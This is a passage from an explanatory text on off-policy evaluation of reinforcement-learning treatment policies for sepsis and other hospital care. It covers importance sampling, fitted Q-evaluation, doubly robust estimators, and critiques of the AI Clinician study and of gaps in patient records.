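The formula also requires the probabilities $\pi_b(a|s)$, which nobody knows when clinicians made the decisions. Researchers estimate them by counting actions in each state or by training a model to predict the clinicians' choices. Small errors multiply over a long stay. If the true probability is 0.5 at each of ten decisions and the estimate is 0.55, the weight is 39% of its correct value.

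### What happens over ten decisions

Suppose a batch contains 20,000 hospital stays of ten decisions each, and the new policy is deterministic, so it always takes the same action in a given state. A stay then has a non-zero weight only if the clinicians made the policy's choice all ten times. If they agree with it independently at each decision with the same probability, we get:

| Probability of agreement at each decision | Expected number of fully matching stays | Weight of each |
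|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | About 2,150 | 9.3 |
| 0.5 | About 20 | 1,024 |
| 0.25 | About 0.02 | 1,048,576 |

In the last row, there is a 98% chance that no stay matches and the estimate is zero. If one stay matches and its return is 100, the estimate is 5,243. The estimator is *unbiased*, meaning that its average over many such batches would be correct, but the estimate from any one batch is useless.

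*Weighted importance sampling* divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of stays:

$$\hat V_{\text{WIS}} = \frac{\sum_i \rho_i G_i}{\sum_i \rho_i}$$

The weighted estimate is always between the lowest and highest returns in the batch. Suppose agreement is 0.5 and every matching stay has a return of 100, the highest possible. With 15 matching stays, the ordinary estimate is 77, and with 25 it is 128, which is impossible. The weighted estimate is 100 both times. It is biased in small samples, but the bias disappears as the batch grows.

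The *per-decision* version uses the fact that an action cannot affect rewards that came before it. It weights each reward only by the ratios up to that step:

$$\hat V_{\text{PDIS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\,\rho^{(i)}_{0:t}\,r^{(i)}_t, \qquad \rho_{0:t} = \prod_{k=0}^{t}\frac{\pi(a_k|s_k)}{\pi_b(a_k|s_k)}$$

With agreement of 0.5, about 10,000 stays contribute to the estimate of the first reward and 625 to the estimate of the fifth, but still only 20 to the estimate of the last. The change therefore makes no difference if the only reward is for survival at the end. We can combine the two versions by dividing the weights at each step by their average at that step, as Yu and Huang (2023) describe in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*.

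Researchers often *soften* a deterministic policy before evaluating it, so that stays that do not match it have small positive weights. The softened policy might take the preferred action with probability 0.99 and spread the remaining 0.01 evenly over the others. But this adds very little information. Suppose there are 25 actions, and a stay matches the policy except at one decision, where clinicians choose the preferred action 50% of the time but took one they choose 10% of the time. That stay counts for about 1/475 as much as a fully matching one.

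### Effective sample size

The *effective sample size* shows how many trajectories an estimate really depends on. A common formula is

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \rho_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \rho_i^2}$$

If 20 stays have equal weights and all the others have zero, the effective sample size is 20. If four stays have weights of 97, 1, 1 and 1, it is only 1.06, because one stay has 97% of the weight. When the effective sample size is small, a few different patients could have changed the estimate completely.

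Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, applied these methods to a policy learned from sepsis records. They used a simpler measure of effective sample size, the number of patients with a non-zero weight, which averaged only 25 out of 3,855 test patients. Even a policy that always took the clinicians' most common action in each state matched the treatment of only 167 patients throughout.

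The 25 patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour steps compared with 13 for all patients, because a short stay gives fewer chances for disagreement. The unweighted estimates were wrong by many orders of magnitude, even though returns could only lie between −100 and 100. The weighted estimates were more realistic but too variable to support firm conclusions about which policy was better.

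### How a bad policy can score well

A large effective sample size doesn't guarantee a good estimate, because the matching patients may differ from those the policy would have to treat. Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control*, warn that a policy of never treating critical sepsis patients could get a misleadingly high score. Clinicians rarely withhold treatment from such patients, so these patients' trajectories would have weights close to zero, and most of the deaths, with their negative rewards, would drop out of the estimate.

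Suppose 900 patients are mildly ill and 100 are critical, and the only decision is whether to treat. Of the mildly ill, 98% survive with or without treatment, and clinicians treat half of them. Clinicians treat all the critical patients, of whom 60% survive, but none would without treatment. The policy "never treat" matches the clinicians' decisions for 450 patients, all of them mildly ill.

| | Survival |
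|---|---|
| Clinicians | 94.2% |
| "Never treat", weighted estimate | 98% |
| "Never treat", true value | 88.2% |

The lack of overlap cannot be seen from the effective sample size of 450, but it can be seen from the average weight, which is 0.9 instead of the 1 expected with overlap. This check is much less useful for long trajectories, because their average weight varies so much by chance. If clinicians left 1% of critical patients untreated, there would be overlap, but a batch with 100 critical patients would still have a 37% chance of containing no untreated ones.

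Gottesman and colleagues saw this happen with real records. One of their weighted estimators rated a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors above both the learned policy and the clinicians. The only patients left in the estimate were those who had received neither treatment, and they had been less ill to begin with. The learned policies themselves also tended to recommend minimal treatment for the most severely ill, for whom the records contained many deaths after aggressive treatment and hardly any cases without it.

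Some studies avoid importance sampling and plot mortality against the difference between the recommended dose and the dose given. A U-shaped curve, with mortality lowest where the two doses agree, is weak evidence that the policy is good, because Gottesman and colleagues got similar curves for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients received larger doses and died more often. Most recommended doses were also so small compared with the largest ones given that nearly every policy looked like no treatment on the graph.

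### Fitted Q-evaluation

*Fitted Q-evaluation* (FQE) estimates Q-values for the new policy and needs no importance weights. It follows the same steps as fitted Q-iteration but replaces the maximum in the target with the new policy's own choice of action:

$$y_i = r_i + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a'|s'_i)\,\hat Q(s'_i,a')$$

After enough rounds, the estimate of the policy's value is the average of $\sum_a \pi(a|s_0)\,\hat Q(s_0,a)$ over the recorded starting states.

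FQE does not require knowledge of the behaviour policy, and it can use stays that match the new policy only part of the way. It needs records of the state-action pairs that the new policy would visit, and a regression that can represent the policy's Q-values and the targets in each round. As the results on coverage showed, evaluation may require an enormous number of records even when the Q-values are exactly linear.

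FQE is still subject to extrapolation error, even though it takes no maximum. In the two-dose example, a regression estimated a value of 8 for the unrecorded high dose, so the learner chose fluids and then the high dose. If FQE uses a similar regression, it will probably repeat the error and give this policy a value of about 8, which would seem to confirm the learner's estimate even in world 1, where the policy earns −10.

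Running FQE on separate records helps with chance errors. If a treatment looked good because two patients in the training records happened to recover, it will probably look worse in other patients. But separate records from the same clinicians will not contain the high dose either.

### The doubly robust estimator

The *doubly robust* estimator starts with predicted values and uses importance weights to correct them. According to *Doubly Robust Off-Policy Actor-Critic Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the idea comes from statistical methods for incomplete data, and researchers first adapted it to single decisions. For one decision, each record contributes

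$$\hat V(s) + \rho\,\big(r - \hat R(s,a)\big)$$

where $\hat R$ is the predicted reward and $\hat V$ is its average under the new policy.

Suppose the drug is worth 6 but the model predicts 8. Half the patients received the drug, so each of them has a weight of 2 and a correction of $2 \times (6-8) = -4$. The other patients have a correction of zero. The average correction is −2, so the estimate is $8 - 2 = 6$, which is correct even though the prediction was wrong. If the model had predicted 6, every correction would have been zero, and the estimate would have been correct even with the wrong weights.

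If the treatment probability and the predicted outcome are both wrong, an error remains. Suppose we think that only a quarter of patients received the drug, so we use a weight of 4. The average correction becomes −4 and the estimate 4, which is 2 too low. Bannon and colleagues give an identity in which the remaining error equals the average product of the relative error in the treatment probability and the error in the predicted outcome. If both errors are small, the remaining error is therefore much smaller.

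*Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) extended the estimator to several decisions. It works backwards from zero after the last step:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}^{(t)} = \hat V(s_t) + \rho_t\Big(r_t + \gamma\,\hat V_{\text{DR}}^{(t+1)} - \hat Q(s_t,a_t)\Big)$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the ratio for step $t$ alone, and $\hat Q$ can come from FQE or a learned model of the environment. The estimator needs overlap, and either the behaviour probabilities or the Q-values must be correct. It cannot correct a guess about an action that nobody took, as the two-dose example shows:

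| Estimator | Drug for everyone (true value 6) | Fluids, then high dose (true value −10 or 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 6 | 0 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 6 | Undefined (0/0) |
| FQE, guessing 8 for the high dose | 6 | 8 |
| Doubly robust, with the same guess | 6 | 8 |

Only the weighted estimator makes the lack of data obvious.

In the sepsis records, the weighted doubly robust estimator gave less variable results than weighted importance sampling, and its estimates seemed to favour the learned policy. But Gottesman and colleagues found that these estimates were too high because the model used to produce them overestimated the policy's value. They calculated that a policy that saved every patient would be worth about 50 if stays were of average length. The model's estimate for the learned policy was about 70, which would require no deaths and stays about half as long.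 Comparing an estimate with the best conceivable result is a simple check for such errors.

### Choosing among candidates

Running a learning algorithm with different settings produces different policies, and someone has to choose one without trying them on patients. An estimator is good enough for this choice if it ranks the policies correctly, even if its estimates of their values are not exact.

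Tang and Wiens tested this with a sepsis simulator, where they could calculate each policy's true value. They trained 96 Q-networks with different sizes, learning rates and numbers of rounds, then ranked the resulting policies using 10,000 separate simulated stays. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the estimated order matched the true order.

| Score used to rank the policies | Rank correlation with true value |
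|---|---|
| FQE | 0.89 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.74 |
| Learned model of the environment | 0.66 |
| Weighted doubly robust, using FQE | 0.64 |
| The learner's own Q-values | Below 0.3 |

The doubly robust method ranked the policies less accurately than either of the methods it combines. Tang and Wiens suggest several possible reasons, including limited data and errors in the estimated behaviour policy. They also found that, for each of the first four scores, the five highest-scoring policies nearly always included one about as good as the best of the 96.

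FQE did well in this experiment, but the simulated clinicians chose treatments uniformly at random, so the records covered every action well. Hospital records have gaps in their coverage, and FQE's estimates there are guesses.

FQE also takes a lot of computation, because it needs a new series of regressions for every candidate policy, whereas importance sampling needs one model of the behaviour policy for all of them. Tang and Wiens therefore used weighted importance sampling to pick a shortlist and ran FQE only on those candidates. With a shortlist of 24, the final choice was at least as good as when they ran FQE on all 96.

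The winning score is likely to be too high, for the same reason that the maximum in Q-learning is. If the errors are independent and normal, as assumed there, the best-looking of 96 equally good policies would appear about 2.5 standard deviations better than it is. A fair estimate of the chosen policy therefore requires records that were not used to train or choose it.

The choice can also depend on how the records happen to be split between training and validation. *Data-Efficient Pipeline for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data* (Nie and Flet-Berliac, 2022) recommends splitting the data several times. For each combination of algorithm and settings, researchers train on one part of each split, evaluate on the other and combine the scores. They then retrain the combination with the best score on all the data. In simulated healthcare, education and robotics tasks, this led to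 better policies than other ways of choosing.

### A worked case: loop diuretics

Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) applied most of these ideas to real records in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*. Loop diuretics are drugs that remove excess fluid from the body, and doctors differ on when to start and stop them. The study covered 36,570 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine from 2015 to 2019 by patients who needed extra oxygen within a day of admission. Each day, the policy decides whether to give a loop diuretic. The only reward comes at discharge, death or day eight, whichever is first, and is −100 if the patient has died and 100 otherwise.

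1. They kept the 6,805 stays from 2019 for the final test and split the earlier stays into training and validation sets in ten different ways.
2. They reduced 243 features per day to a small number of states by clustering similar patients, and treated the choice of clustering as another setting to tune.
3. They estimated the behaviour policy from how often clinicians gave the drug in each state.
4. They learned policies with a batch constraint and a penalty for uncertainty, chose the settings by weighted importance sampling across the ten splits, and retrained on all the earlier stays.
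5. They evaluated the final policy on the 2019 stays.

Where the choice of action seemed to make little difference, the policy copied the clinicians' probabilities. This also makes evaluation easier, because the importance ratio at those decisions is 1. In the example with 20,000 stays and agreement of 0.5, if the policy copied the clinicians' probabilities at seven of the ten decisions, the recorded actions would need to match its choices at only the other three, leaving about 2,500 usable stays instead of 20.

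The final policy used 60 states. It copied the clinicians in 36 and recommended their more common choice in 22. In the other two, it always recommended the drug, although clinicians gave it only about a third of the time. The effective sample size was 3,168, nearly half of the test set.

| | All 2019 stays | Stays that included either of the two states |
|---|---|---|
| Number of stays | 6,805 | 2,152 |
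| Estimated mortality, clinicians | 6.22% | 3.80% |
| Estimated mortality, learned policy | 5.70% | 2.22% |
| Reduction in percentage points | 0.52 | 1.58 |
| 95% interval for the reduction | −0.03 to 1.05 | 0.38 to 2.75 |
| Effective sample size | 3,168 | 550 |

The overall improvement would mean about 35 fewer deaths. Its interval just includes zero, although a one-sided test gave $P = 0.03$. The evidence for the smaller group is stronger, but treatment can affect which patients reach those two states, so the group's two mortality figures may describe somewhat different patients.

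Lee and colleagues also removed parts of their procedure and looked at the worst policy that could result. When the policy no longer copied clinicians in any state, no candidate reached an effective sample size of even 10% of the validation set. With copying kept, the worst results were:

| Data splits | Clusterings tried | Estimated mortality in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| One | One | 7.46% |
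| One | Several | 6.24% |
| Several | One | 6.00% |
| Several | Several | 5.70% |

A single split and clustering could therefore, by chance, produce a policy that looked worse than the clinicians. Gottesman and colleagues had seen similar instability in the sepsis records. When they repeated the clustering from different random starting points, the new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices.

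The diuretic study is limited because it used records from one hospital, ignored doses and other drugs, and allowed only one decision a day. Other estimators showed similar improvements, but they used the same records and would share any error caused by information missing from those records. Lee and colleagues regard the result as a preliminary step towards prospective studies. The policy was close to current practice, which made a fairly precise estimate possible but limited how much the policy could improve on that practice.

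### When rewards are missing

All these estimators assume that the batch contains the rewards. Patients who feel worse may be less likely to fill in a questionnaire, so whether a reward is missing can depend on the reward itself. Suppose half of all patients would report 0 and half would report 10, but only 20% of those who would report 0 respond, compared with 80% of the others. The average recorded reward is then 8 instead of 5, and collecting more records in the same way will not correct the error.

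Wei, Qu and Miao (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, use the next state to fill in missing rewards. For example, a patient who skipped the questionnaire may still have had blood tests the next day. From the tuples with recorded rewards, they learn a function of the state, action and next state whose average, for any given true reward, equals that reward. They substitute its output for the missing rewards and then run a version of FQE. The method requires that the next state carry information about the reward and that, given the state, action and reward, whether the reward is missing does not depend on the next state.

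They tested the method on records of 13,943 sepsis patients. No rewards were missing from these records, so they deleted between 20% and 80% of the rewards, in a way that depended on the rewards' values. Their estimates stayed closer than any other method's to those of FQE on the complete data. That comparison shows how well the method recovers missing rewards, but not whether FQE on the complete data estimated the policy's value accurately. They acknowledge that unrecorded factors could also affect which rewards are missing and so bias the estimates.

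### What a simulator can and cannot measure

Researchers can run a policy in a simulator and measure its value there directly. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) builds simulated patients from intensive care records. Each one combines simplified equations of physiology with a neural network that learns what the equations miss. The sepsis version tracks six physiological variables and three treatments, and can predict a patient's state after any length of time instead of only at fixed steps.

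One experiment tested policies learned from fixed data on ten simulated patients. After 96 hours, the patients' average SOFA score, where lower is better, was 5.16 under the behaviour policy, which had learned by interacting with the same patients. The best offline policy, from a variant of CQL trained separately for each patient, reached 5.82, and the DQN policies averaged between 7.74 and 9.34. With only real records, measuring differences like these would have required an estimator, which would have added its own errors.

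However, these are true values only for the simulated patients. In one example, a model fitted to a real patient's whole record predicted that patient's course with an error of 0.31, while a model fitted to other patients had an error of 0.85. The simulator omits anything outside its six variables, such as a family's decision to stop treatment, and its random variation follows a simple normal distribution. As with MOPO, the simulator's response to a treatment that clinicians rarely gave is partly a guess, so a policy can do well in the simulator by using treatments whose real effects nobody has recorded.

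## Why are gaps in patient records dangerous?

Gaps in patient records are dangerous because clinicians usually have a reason for not giving a treatment, and the records rarely show why. If a program recommends a treatment that doesn't appear in the records, it may harm patients in a way their doctors knew how to avoid. But if it never recommends such treatments, it may miss a better one that nobody has tried.

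Much of the research on this problem concerns sepsis. Traditionally, doctors give fluids until more fluid stops helping, then add a vasopressor if blood pressure is still too low. Patients whose blood pressure cannot be kept up with fluids alone are in septic shock, and more than 40% of them die in hospital. *Artificial intelligence in health care* notes that a single blood pressure target no longer seems right for everyone, and that doctors still debate the balance between fluids and vasopressors. Because of this, doctors treat similar patients differently, and their records may show which choices work better.

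### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt to learn from such records is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). They set up the problem as follows.

| Element | Choice |
|---|---|
| Training records | 17,083 admissions to five intensive care units at a Boston teaching hospital |
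| Test records | 79,073 admissions to 128 other units across the United States |
| Time step | Four hours, for up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis |
| State | One of 750 clusters of similar patients, based on 48 variables, plus two end states for death and discharge |
| Action | One of five fluid levels with one of five vasopressor levels, giving 25 combinations |
| Reward | 100 for survival and −100 for death, at the end of the trajectory |
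| Discount factor | 0.99 |

They counted how often each action in each state led to each possible next state and turned the counts into transition probabilities. They then found the best policy by *policy iteration*, which calculates the value of every action under the current policy, switches to the best action in each state, and repeats until the policy stops changing.

They built 500 models in this way, each from a different random 80% of the Boston admissions, and evaluated each model's policy on the remaining 20% using weighted importance sampling. They chose the policy with the highest lower confidence bound and tested it on the second database. Its estimated median value there was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the clinicians. It recommended less fluid on average than the clinicians gave, and would have given vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with their 17%.

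The estimate of 84.5 looks too high. If stays in the second database were about as long as in Boston, where they averaged 14.4 steps, discounting reduces the reward for survival to about 87. The clinicians' value of 56.9 then corresponds to a mortality of 17%, close to the 16.4% who died in hospital. By the same rough conversion, 84.5 corresponds to a mortality below 2%, so better doses of two treatments would have to prevent about nine deaths in ten, which is implausible.

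The comparison also depended on how the researchers estimated the clinicians' policy. When Komorowski and colleagues kept the AI policy fixed and re-estimated the clinicians' policy from 500 different clusterings, the lower bound for the AI policy exceeded the upper bound for the clinicians for only 66.4% of the clusterings.

### How many records each treatment had

With 750 states and 25 actions, there are 18,750 state-action pairs. Each model learned from 13,666 admissions averaging 14.4 steps, or about 197,000 decisions. That is an average of 10.5 decisions per pair.

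The records are spread very unevenly across state-action pairs. If the Boston clinicians also used vasopressors 17% of the time, the 3,750 pairs without a vasopressor would average 44 decisions each, and the 15,000 pairs with one would average 2.2. Each pair also needs a probability for every possible next state, so the full table has over 14 million entries.

Komorowski and colleagues excluded transitions that occurred fewer than five times, so that the policy could choose only among treatments clinicians gave relatively often. This rules out the worst guesses, but five records are still weak evidence. If a treatment kills 45% of patients, there is a 5% chance that all five patients in a sample will survive. With thousands of pairs of patient state and treatment, some harmful treatments will have only survivors in their records by chance.

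Replying to critics in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) reported that clinicians had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. An average state has about 263 recorded decisions, and 5% of that is about 13, so in the other 237 states the recommendation would typically be based on 13 decisions or fewer.

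### Why a treatment may be missing

A state-action pair can be missing from medical records for quite different reasons, and the right response depends on the reason.

| Why nobody gave the treatment | Example | If a policy recommends it | If a policy avoids it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians know that it is harmful | Leaving a patient in deep shock untreated | The patient may die | Patients lose nothing |
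| Nobody has tried it | A low dose of vasopressor much earlier than is customary | It may help or harm | Patients may miss a better treatment |
| It was unavailable | A dialysis machine during a shortage | It may help where the machine is available | Patients elsewhere go without it because one hospital lacked it |

The batch has the same empty entry in all three cases. In a game, an agent may have skipped an action by chance. But if clinicians could have given a treatment to hundreds of similar patients and never did, this suggests they expected it to do harm.

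Knowing the reason for a gap can change the decision even though the batch stays the same. In the two-dose example, the high dose was worth giving only if the probability of world 2 was above 0.8. A pharmacist who knows that doctors avoid the dose because of its side effects would put that probability far lower, while one who knows that the hospital never stocked the drug has no such reason to lower it.

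Researchers can also create gaps by leaving out possible actions. Gottesman and colleagues trained a program that could decide only when to intubate patients (put a breathing tube into the windpipe). It recommended intubation noticeably more often than clinicians did, because it had learned to recognise patients who needed more care but had no other treatment to recommend. The excess disappeared when the researchers added fluids and vasopressors to its choices.

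### Why the sickest patients are most at risk

Gottesman and colleagues' sepsis policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the most severely ill patients, because the records rarely showed what happens to such patients without aggressive treatment. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) also describes a learned policy that recommended less aggressive treatment in severe sepsis.

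The choice of reward can make this worse. Suppose a table of Q-values starts at zero, and ignore discounting. With rewards of 100 for survival and −100 for death, a treatment after which a share $m$ of patients die has the value

$$100(1-m) - 100m = 100(1-2m)$$

Suppose survival scores +100 and death −100. If 60% of severely ill patients die despite aggressive treatment, that treatment has a value of −20. No such patient in the records went untreated, so "no treatment" keeps its initial value of 0, and an ordinary learner would choose it. That initial value amounts to assuming that half of untreated patients survive.

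Now suppose death gives 0 instead of −100. Aggressive treatment is then worth 40, and the initial value of 0 is now the value of certain death, so the learner chooses aggressive treatment. The two reward schemes rank all recorded treatments in the same order but lead to opposite decisions about the missing one. Keeping the first scheme but starting the table at −100 would have the same effect.

When a neural network estimates the value of a treatment missing from the records, the estimate depends on how the network generalises. Mildly ill patients often recover without treatment, so the network may wrongly predict that severely ill patients would too. The AI Clinician avoided both problems by excluding rare actions.

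### When plenty of records still mislead

Even with plenty of records, a treatment can look better or worse than it is because of a *confounder*, something that influences both the choice of treatment and the outcome. In intensive care, the obvious confounder is the severity of the illness. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) point out in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* that severely ill patients may receive fluids earlier than others and still do worse. An analysis that ignores severity could conclude that early fluids are harmful.

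Suppose 1,000 patients have the same recorded state, but half are mildly ill and half severely ill. Doctors can see the difference at the bedside and give the high dose mostly to the severely ill. The high dose lowers mortality in both groups.

| | Low dose | High dose |
|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 45 of 450 die (10%) | 4 of 50 die (8%) |
| Severely ill | 50 of 100 die (50%) | 160 of 400 die (40%) |
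| Everyone in the recorded state | 95 of 550 die (17.3%) | 164 of 450 die (36.4%) |

The learner has only the figures in the last row, so it gives everyone the low dose. Of 1,000 such patients, 300 would die, compared with 259 if the doctors chose the doses and 240 if everyone received the high dose.

Pessimism does not solve this problem. The penalty used earlier for one-step decisions, with a failure probability of 0.001, would lower the estimated survival by about 9 percentage points for the low dose and 10 for the high dose, so the low dose would still look much better. A million more records would shrink the penalties and make the wrong answer look more certain.

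Adding severity to the state would fix the comparison in this example, but it can create new gaps. If doctors had given the high dose to all 500 severely ill patients, the new state for severe illness would have no records of the low dose. A more detailed state separates patients who need different treatment, but it leaves more state-action pairs without records.

Gottesman and colleagues explain that no statistical test can confirm that the records include every confounder, so researchers have to rely on clinical knowledge. Even a recorded confounder can be left out when researchers summarise a patient's history. The effect of a vasopressor may depend on the last dose, the total dose so far or the time of each dose, and clusters based on current measurements may capture none of these. When Gottesman and colleagues increased the number of clusters from 100 to 200, the new policies agreed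 with the original on only 14% of treatment choices.

Komorowski and colleagues tried to remove one confounder from their data. When doctors decide that further treatment is futile, they may stop vasopressors, and the patient soon dies. The doctors are no longer trying to maximise survival, so a program should not learn from these decisions. The researchers therefore excluded patients who had come off vasopressors by the end of data collection and died within the next 24 hours.

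However, this rule selects patients partly by their outcome. If doctors stopped a vasopressor because a patient seemed to be recovering, and the patient unexpectedly died that night, the rule would exclude that patient too. Similar patients who survived would stay in the data, so stopping the drug could look safer than it was.

### What the critics found, and the replies

The AI Clinician paper also reported the estimated value of giving no drugs. In most of the 500 models, that estimate was higher than the value of the clinicians' treatment. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, took this as a sign that something was wrong with the model or the evaluation.

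They partly blamed the evaluation. A policy can improve its score by disagreeing with clinicians about the hardest cases, because those patients' deaths then barely lower its score, as in the earlier "never treat" example.

In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the no-drug estimate covers only the healthiest patients, but denied that the same bias explained their result. If it did, they argued, the AI Clinician would mostly recommend no drugs, but it recommended vasopressors more often than clinicians used them. This is good evidence that the policy had not simply learned to withhold treatment. It doesn't show that the score was fair, though, because the score depended on patients whose doctors happened to give the treatment the policy recommended, and these patients may have been unusual in other ways.

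Jeter and colleagues also tried to reproduce the method, using one-hour steps and 5,366 patients from the Boston database who had received both fluids and vasopressors. Their best policy had an estimated value of 40, which they equated with 30% mortality, compared with 40% under the clinicians. But it recommended no treatment for one patient during many hours when the patient's blood pressure was below the usual minimum of 65.

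Komorowski and colleagues objected that this was a different model trained on a much smaller group of patients. That group left out everyone who had not received both treatments, which excluded some of the hardest decisions, those about whether to start a treatment at all. They also thought that one patient's record proved nothing, particularly as the doctors had accepted a blood pressure of around 50 for more than ten hours. They suspected that the doctors had a reason that was not recorded. They may well be right, but unrecorded reasons could also have affected treatment in their own, much larger dataset.

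Another disagreement concerned the reward, which depended only on survival. Jeter and colleagues argued that without a reward for keeping blood pressure up, the program could not learn what vasopressors are for and might give them to patients with normal pressure. Komorowski and colleagues replied that treatments that improve short-term measurements sometimes reduce long-term survival. Their reply is convincing on this point, and Gottesman and colleagues also warn that a program rewarded only for blood pressure could cause lasting harm by giving too much vasopressor. However, a reward that comes only at the end makes it harder to learn which of many decisions mattered.

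Jeter and colleagues had also asked for evidence that the transition probabilities fitted the data. Komorowski and colleagues simulated 2.5 million trajectories under the clinicians' policy and found a mortality of 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the data. But this comparison tests the model mainly on common treatments. It provides little evidence about what happens after less common ones, which the new policy would use more often.

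The original paper had also reported that mortality was lowest when clinicians gave doses close to the recommended ones. Gottesman and colleagues had already obtained similar graphs for random doses. According to the reply, the graphs had a further weakness because they used each patient's average difference from the recommended dose, so a patient who received a litre too much fluid and later a litre too little would count as a perfect match.

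Komorowski and colleagues stressed that the AI Clinician was a proof of concept and far from ready to treat patients. Three of them, Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, also helped write the 2019 guidelines, which conclude that learning from records will be most reliable for refining existing practice, not for discovering new treatments.

In *Position: Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reexamination*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) found similar problems across reinforcement learning research on dynamic treatment regimes, which are rules for adapting treatment as a patient's condition changes. Their case study used a public sepsis dataset and more than 17,000 evaluation experiments. They criticise studies for using inconsistent and possibly inconclusive measures of success, and for defining states, actions and rewards in many different ways. They also criticise studies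 for often omitting comparisons with naive policies and with ordinary supervised learning, which would include copying the clinicians. Comparison with one naive policy, the no-drug policy, gave readers of the AI Clinician paper much more reason to question its evaluation.

### What happens inside a four-hour step

Records arrive at irregular times, so researchers usually divide them into equal time steps, which can hide the order of events. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is 75 at eight o'clock, falls to 50 at nine and returns to 75 at half past nine, after a nurse starts a vasopressor. The average from eight to noon is about 72. The four-hour record therefore shows a vasopressor given to a patient with normal blood pressure, and a program may learn to give vasopressors to such patients. Jeter and colleagues describe this danger and add that long steps hide rapid deterioration, when treatment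 matters most. Komorowski and colleagues accepted that four hours was "quite coarse" and called it an initial compromise between detail and available data.

In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) tested time steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same 18,377 patient stays. They rescaled the fluid levels to the step length and used the same learning procedure throughout. They also paired each state with the treatment in the next step, so that the state could not include that treatment's effects.

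This corrects the order of events but can separate a treatment from its cause. Four-hour steps would match the vasopressor given after nine o'clock with the measurements from four to eight, before the patient's blood pressure fell. One-hour steps would match it with the measurements from eight to nine, which still miss the fall but describe the patient just before it.

To compare policies fairly, Sun and Tang converted each policy's actions so that they could test it on records with every step length. Survival counted as 100 and death as 0, so a policy's value is roughly its survival rate in per cent. The table shows results for policies that used one fixed model of the clinicians' behaviour.

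| Step used for learning | Estimated value on one-hour records | Estimated value on four-hour records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 | 94.9 |
| 2 hours | 96.3 | 94.9 |
| 4 hours | 97.6 | 94.9 |
| 8 hours | 93.3 | 94.4 |

The clinicians' value was 94.1. Sun and Tang discount the value of 97.6 because its effective sample size was only 26, and conclude that one- and two-hour steps gave the best and most stable results overall. The evidence for this is modest. On one-hour records, the 95% intervals for the two-hour policy (94.1 to 98.0) and the eight-hour policy (91.6 to 96.4) overlap. On four-hour records, the policies were almost equal.

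Shorter steps also make evaluation harder. An 80-hour trajectory has 10 decisions with eight-hour steps and 80 with one-hour steps, so the policy and the clinicians have many more chances to disagree. In validation, the effective sample size reached over 350 with eight-hour steps but only about 80 with one-hour steps.

The step length is one of several choices that can change what a program recommends. In *Is deep reinforcement learning ready for practical applications in healthcare*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2021) varied the input features, time steps, reward and random seed of a sepsis program, and found that these settings could significantly change the learned policy. Modeling time as continuous, as the MedGym simulator (2026) does, avoids having to choose a fixed step.

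### Wrong times and lost treatments

Errors in recorded times matter more when steps are shorter. Suppose a nurse records every treatment ten minutes late, and treatments are equally likely at any time. About 4% of treatments end up in the wrong step if steps are four hours long, and about 17% if they are one hour long. The extra detail from shorter steps is useful only if the recorded times are accurate enough.

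A correct timestamp can also mislead. Hospitals often record a laboratory result under the time the blood sample was taken, although the result arrives later. The AI Clinician could therefore use results that the doctors did not yet have. Komorowski and colleagues tested the effect by moving the results of slower laboratory tests four hours later in the second database. The policy's estimated value hardly changed, rising from 84.5 to 85.1. This suggests that early access to the results did not explain the high score, although this check used the same estimator as before.

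Treatments can also be missing from the records. The second database contained over 10,000 different free-text labels for prescriptions of norepinephrine, a common vasopressor. Many hospitals recorded prescriptions but not the rate at which pumps delivered the drug. Komorowski and colleagues excluded 331 of 459 intensive care units because of insufficient data. Jeter and colleagues thought such large exclusions cast doubt on the quality of the remaining data. The reply defended them as a cautious way to handle real hospital data.

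If a hospital fails to record a treatment, the batch may show "no drug" followed by the drug's outcome. Suppose 1,000 critically ill patients all receive a vasopressor and 60% survive, but none would have survived without it. If the hospital loses 5% of the treatment records, 50 patients appear untreated, and about 30 of them survive, so untreated critically ill patients seem to do as well as treated ones.

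This kind of error is worse than an empty entry because it also gets past the usual protection, which is to exclude actions with too few records. A rule that requires at least five records would accept "no drug" here, which has 50. More data from the same hospital would add false records in the same proportion.

The reward can also be wrong, for example if a hospital records a death as a discharge. Methods that fill in missing rewards, such as the 2026 method of Wei and colleagues, do not correct rewards or treatments that were recorded incorrectly.

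### Staying close to clinical practice

The simplest medical safeguard is to recommend only treatments that clinicians already give to similar patients. Gottesman and colleagues advise all researchers to do this, because nobody can evaluate a treatment that nobody tried. A program could still show which of the existing choices worked best and help clinicians imitate "the best doctors at their best moments", though Gottesman and colleagues do not expect it to find an amazing new treatment in old records.

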